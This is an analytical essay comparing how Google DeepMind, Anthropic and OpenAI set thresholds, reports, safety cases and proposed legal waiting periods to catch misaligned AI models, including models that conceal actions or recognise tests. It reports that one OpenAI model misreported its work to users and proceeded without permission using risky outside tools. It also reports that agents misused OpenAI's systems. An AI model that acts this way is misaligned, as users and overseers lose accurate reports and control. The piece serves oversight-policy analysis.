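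The stealth level is less likely to trigger too late because it measures concealment, which a disloyal model would need, and because a model can reach it without being an outstanding researcher. It also causes fewer burdensome false alarms than a threshold with heavier requirements would, because Google adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, only if its assessment finds the risk unacceptable without them.

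Google also considers how it uses a model. It defines high-risk internal deployments as uses that could enable severe harm, such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating AI research. Google's reviewers must accept the remaining risk before such a use begins, but Google can continue developing the model without that acceptance.

Google's response could still come late, because it commits to a full capability assessment before a model's first external release but sets no similar deadline for first internal use. Google tests models during development, but a model could do months of high-risk work before anyone established that it had reached the stealth level.

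The other gap is between the two steps, because Google's framework requires a safety case for misalignment only at the research levels. A model that was ordinary at research would not need one, however good it became at hiding its actions. Google would have to rely on its periodic assessments, and it does not say how often it will carry them out.

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (frontierrisk, 2026) also criticises the stealth level. The author works at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but was giving a personal view. The author welcomes the new warning levels as good practice that other companies should consider, and considers the stealth level arguably the most important of them to get right. However, the author calls its definition "notably vague" and points out that Google names no evaluations for deciding whether a model has reached it.

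This criticism is fair, although the definition is slightly better than Google's previous one. The new level refers to "basic oversight mechanisms" and is based on what the model could do without additional safeguards, so better monitoring can no longer move a model below it, as it could with the old Level 2. Google still doesn't define basic oversight, so the same problem could still arise.

### Reports that need no trigger

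A developer that assesses risk at regular intervals doesn't need to notice when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its released models and any internal models that it has judged could pose significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, these internal models include any that do large-scale research fully autonomously. METR similarly assessed four companies over a fixed period, whatever models they were using.

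A risk report can cover access, monitoring and past incidents as well as capability, so it is less likely than a single test to measure the wrong thing. It also adds little burden when a model is harmless, since most of what it requires is staff time.

The main weakness of reporting on a fixed schedule is delay. Each Risk Report describes Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If the company started using a new internal model the day after that date and published its next report six months after the current one, the model would be in use for about seven months before a report covered it. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it would more than triple in that time.

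Anthropic reduces this delay with extra updates. It promises to publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly more risk. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, and its policy sets no deadline for making it, so the reporting schedule still depends partly on a trigger.

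Anthropic also keeps a lot of other discretion. It must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, but apart from its commitments about competitors, no level of risk obliges it to stop. It decides what to redact from the public version. Outside review is required only for heavily redacted reports on models past the automated research threshold.

Several rules limit this discretion. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Since April, the independent trust that helps oversee Anthropic has been able to request an outside review. The trust must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company. The reviewers can publish their disagreements as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

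Anthropic must also maintain the safeguards it describes in its reports, such as monitoring a certain kind of work, or report any change, generally in its next Risk Report. Readers can therefore compare reports and notice when a safeguard disappears. This record is only as reliable as Anthropic's reporting, but a fixed capability threshold gives outsiders no such record.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, appreciates the reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google have published, and finds that they often reveal embarrassing or alarming things about the companies. But he doubts that anyone could specify a report that an unwilling developer would find difficult to game. A company could include every required heading and still leave out what matters, and he thinks the most that outsiders could do is notice.

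### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's framework has the firmest written rules of the three, since it requires sufficient safeguards for a model at Critical even during development. In the current version, from OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight.

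In August, OpenAI announced a rewrite of the document, which mostly dates back to 2023. Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. OpenAI did not present the change only as a response to the Hugging Face breach. It said it was also introducing alignment and security safeguards earlier in development, and applying stronger ones as it scales up the later stages of training.

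OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by the start of December, so outsiders don't know how it will treat autonomy. It would be the natural place to settle the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, but the disputed wording remains in force until the new framework is published.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI has proposed structured safety documentation for every frontier reinforcement learning run. It wants this documentation to eventually become a full safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be difficult to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

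The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines, under which developers should penalise models that try to exploit the test environment and clean their training data to avoid rewarding cheating. They should also attack their own test environments to find weaknesses, and store records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter later. A live monitor should be able to alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it does harm.

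The guidelines don't depend on autonomy or research skill, so a developer could start monitoring a model without knowing whether it had crossed a threshold. This should make safeguards less likely to start too late during training. A live monitor might have stopped the agents that misused OpenAI's systems in May. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation. The safeguards that OpenAI described in November extend from research to release, so they would cover more of what happened in July.

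A developer would still have to decide which runs count as frontier runs. If OpenAI defines them by computing power, a small run that taught a model to deceive people might need no documentation. A definition based on expected capability would again require predicting what a model will be able to do, which is difficult.

The guidelines also include a trigger based on behaviour. OpenAI suggests that developers track how often models recognise that they're being tested and set levels at which a run can't continue. This addresses a weakness in other evidence about behaviour. But a model might recognise a test without writing that down, so developers would need a measure of recognition that doesn't rely entirely on what the model writes.

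OpenAI has already cancelled the release of one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behaviour. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, even when this meant using outside tools that might be unsafe.

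A capability threshold would not have distinguished this model from an honest one that was equally capable. OpenAI could compare it with GPT-6 Astra on the same alignment tests, so it didn't need an absolute measure of misalignment to see that something had gone wrong. But with such comparisons, each model in a series could be slightly more misaligned than the last without any of them failing. The comparisons also depend on a model misbehaving openly in tests, which a more careful model might not do.

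OpenAI's September framework for misalignment incidents could supply evidence from outside the tests. It sets criteria and timelines for public disclosure, which OpenAI says apply even before it has fully explained or fixed the behaviour. Outsiders could use regular disclosures to see whether problems were becoming more frequent, although OpenAI would have to find each incident first.

The blogger thezvi wasn't sure that the proposed safety cases would be enough, but thought that implementing them fully would put the industry "miles ahead" of its current position. That depends on OpenAI turning the guidelines into requirements, and the company says it is working on a framework to do so.

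### Giving an outside authority the power to stop a model

A developer can relax any of these designs by changing its own policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants legislation that would prevent this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles that include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

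Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes proposed rules that would require developers to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it. If a model reached a certain level of capability without safety and security standards to match, the authorities could block its training or deployment. This is still a capability threshold, but a company couldn't remove it as its models approached it. It would also answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, because it would bind competitors too.

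Amodei also proposes that developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation. The authorities could extend the wait. This would give people time to study a model before it could tamper with its successor, whether or not the model had crossed a threshold for autonomy or research.

Such a rule would also apply to well-behaved models. If a developer finished a significantly better model every four months, it could not use its newest model to improve the next one for two to three of those months. Amodei presumably accepts this delay because the rule is meant to slow self-improvement.

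Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days, which Amodei describes as a first step. An 11-week study like METR's at Anthropic would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one. During the trial, Anthropic may also use a new model for safety and security research once it judges the model safe for internal use. That is sensible if the model is well aligned, but it would give a misaligned model early access to safety research.

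Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that AI safety experts think the proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A ban would still require choosing a threshold for "too powerful".

OpenAI's proposed limits have a similar problem. They would depend mainly on perplexity, but OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that labs' figures are hard to compare, according to InfoCom, a Greek news site citing TechCrunch. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, and the company has not said how anyone would enforce the limits.

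### Comparing the designs

The ratings in the table are judgements based on how each design works. No developer has used any of the newer designs long enough to show how often it fails.

| Design | Late triggers | False alarms | Can people measure it? | Can outsiders enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold for autonomy or AI research | Likely for insider-like harm | Likely for capable, well-behaved models | Yes, until models pass all the tests | Only if the developer can't change it |
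| Anthropic's high-stakes threshold | Less likely | Less likely for models with little access | Poorly, without stated tests | No, the standard is a recommendation |
| Google's stealth level | Less likely, if Google tests before internal use | Less costly, because the response is light | Poorly, without stated tests | No, Google judges its own models |
| Risk Reports | Possible delay of months | Cheap | Dates are easy to check, but levels of risk are not | Mostly through publicity |
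| Safety cases for training | Less likely during training | Every frontier run needs documentation | Partly, since monitoring and records are easy to check | Not yet |
| Legal waiting period | Less likely | Every much stronger model has to wait | The wait is easy to check, but "much stronger" needs a definition | Yes, if a law passes |

The designs also protect against different things. A waiting period delays a model's influence on its successor but doesn't show whether the model is misaligned. A Risk Report might reveal misalignment, but the company still decides how to respond. Anthropic already combines several designs, so a weakness in one matters less if another covers it.

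### Do flexible standards bind less than fixed ones?

Fixed rules make it easier for outsiders to see when a company has broken a commitment. If a developer promises to stop when a model completes half of a set of tasks, anyone with the results can see whether it kept its promise, but a developer that promises a strong argument can nearly always claim to have made one.

The critics of flexible standards are mostly worried about who decides. Thezvi asks who would audit the risk assessments that Amodei wants the law to require. He accepts that developers already use outside testing, but doubts that the results have any force. He also thinks companies have not given their embedded evaluators all the access an ordinary employee has, because they want to protect their intellectual property. The GovAI author similarly criticizes Google for not explaining in its framework who can block a deployment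 or what happens when its teams disagree. Google may involve outside experts, but doesn't commit to doing so in particular circumstances.

Anthropic reasonably defends flexibility by arguing that specific lists of safeguards for future models proved too rigid. Fixed thresholds have not been very binding in practice either, since Anthropic removed two of them. It published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its own board approves each change.

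Laws such as California's SB 53 may not make these standards much firmer, because Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to meet their legal obligations. Anthropic says its main policy may serve some regulatory requirements but isn't designed to cover them all, so breaking a promise that appears only in that policy might not break the law. Thezvi criticises Anthropic for being willing to make one submission for the law and another "for real". The GovAI author is pleased that Google doesn't seem to have separated its legal compliance document from its main policy.

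OpenAI's legal document covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from OpenAI's models getting around oversight. This risk includes the kind of misalignment that matters most here, but "in some cases" leaves OpenAI room to decide when the document applies to internal models.

A developer can also set fixed procedures while leaving its judgements flexible. Anthropic does this with its Risk Reports, which have deadlines, required contents and rules about who must see them. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures, but not of the quality of the results. A reviewer could find that Anthropic had published every report on time, even if all of them had underestimated the risk.
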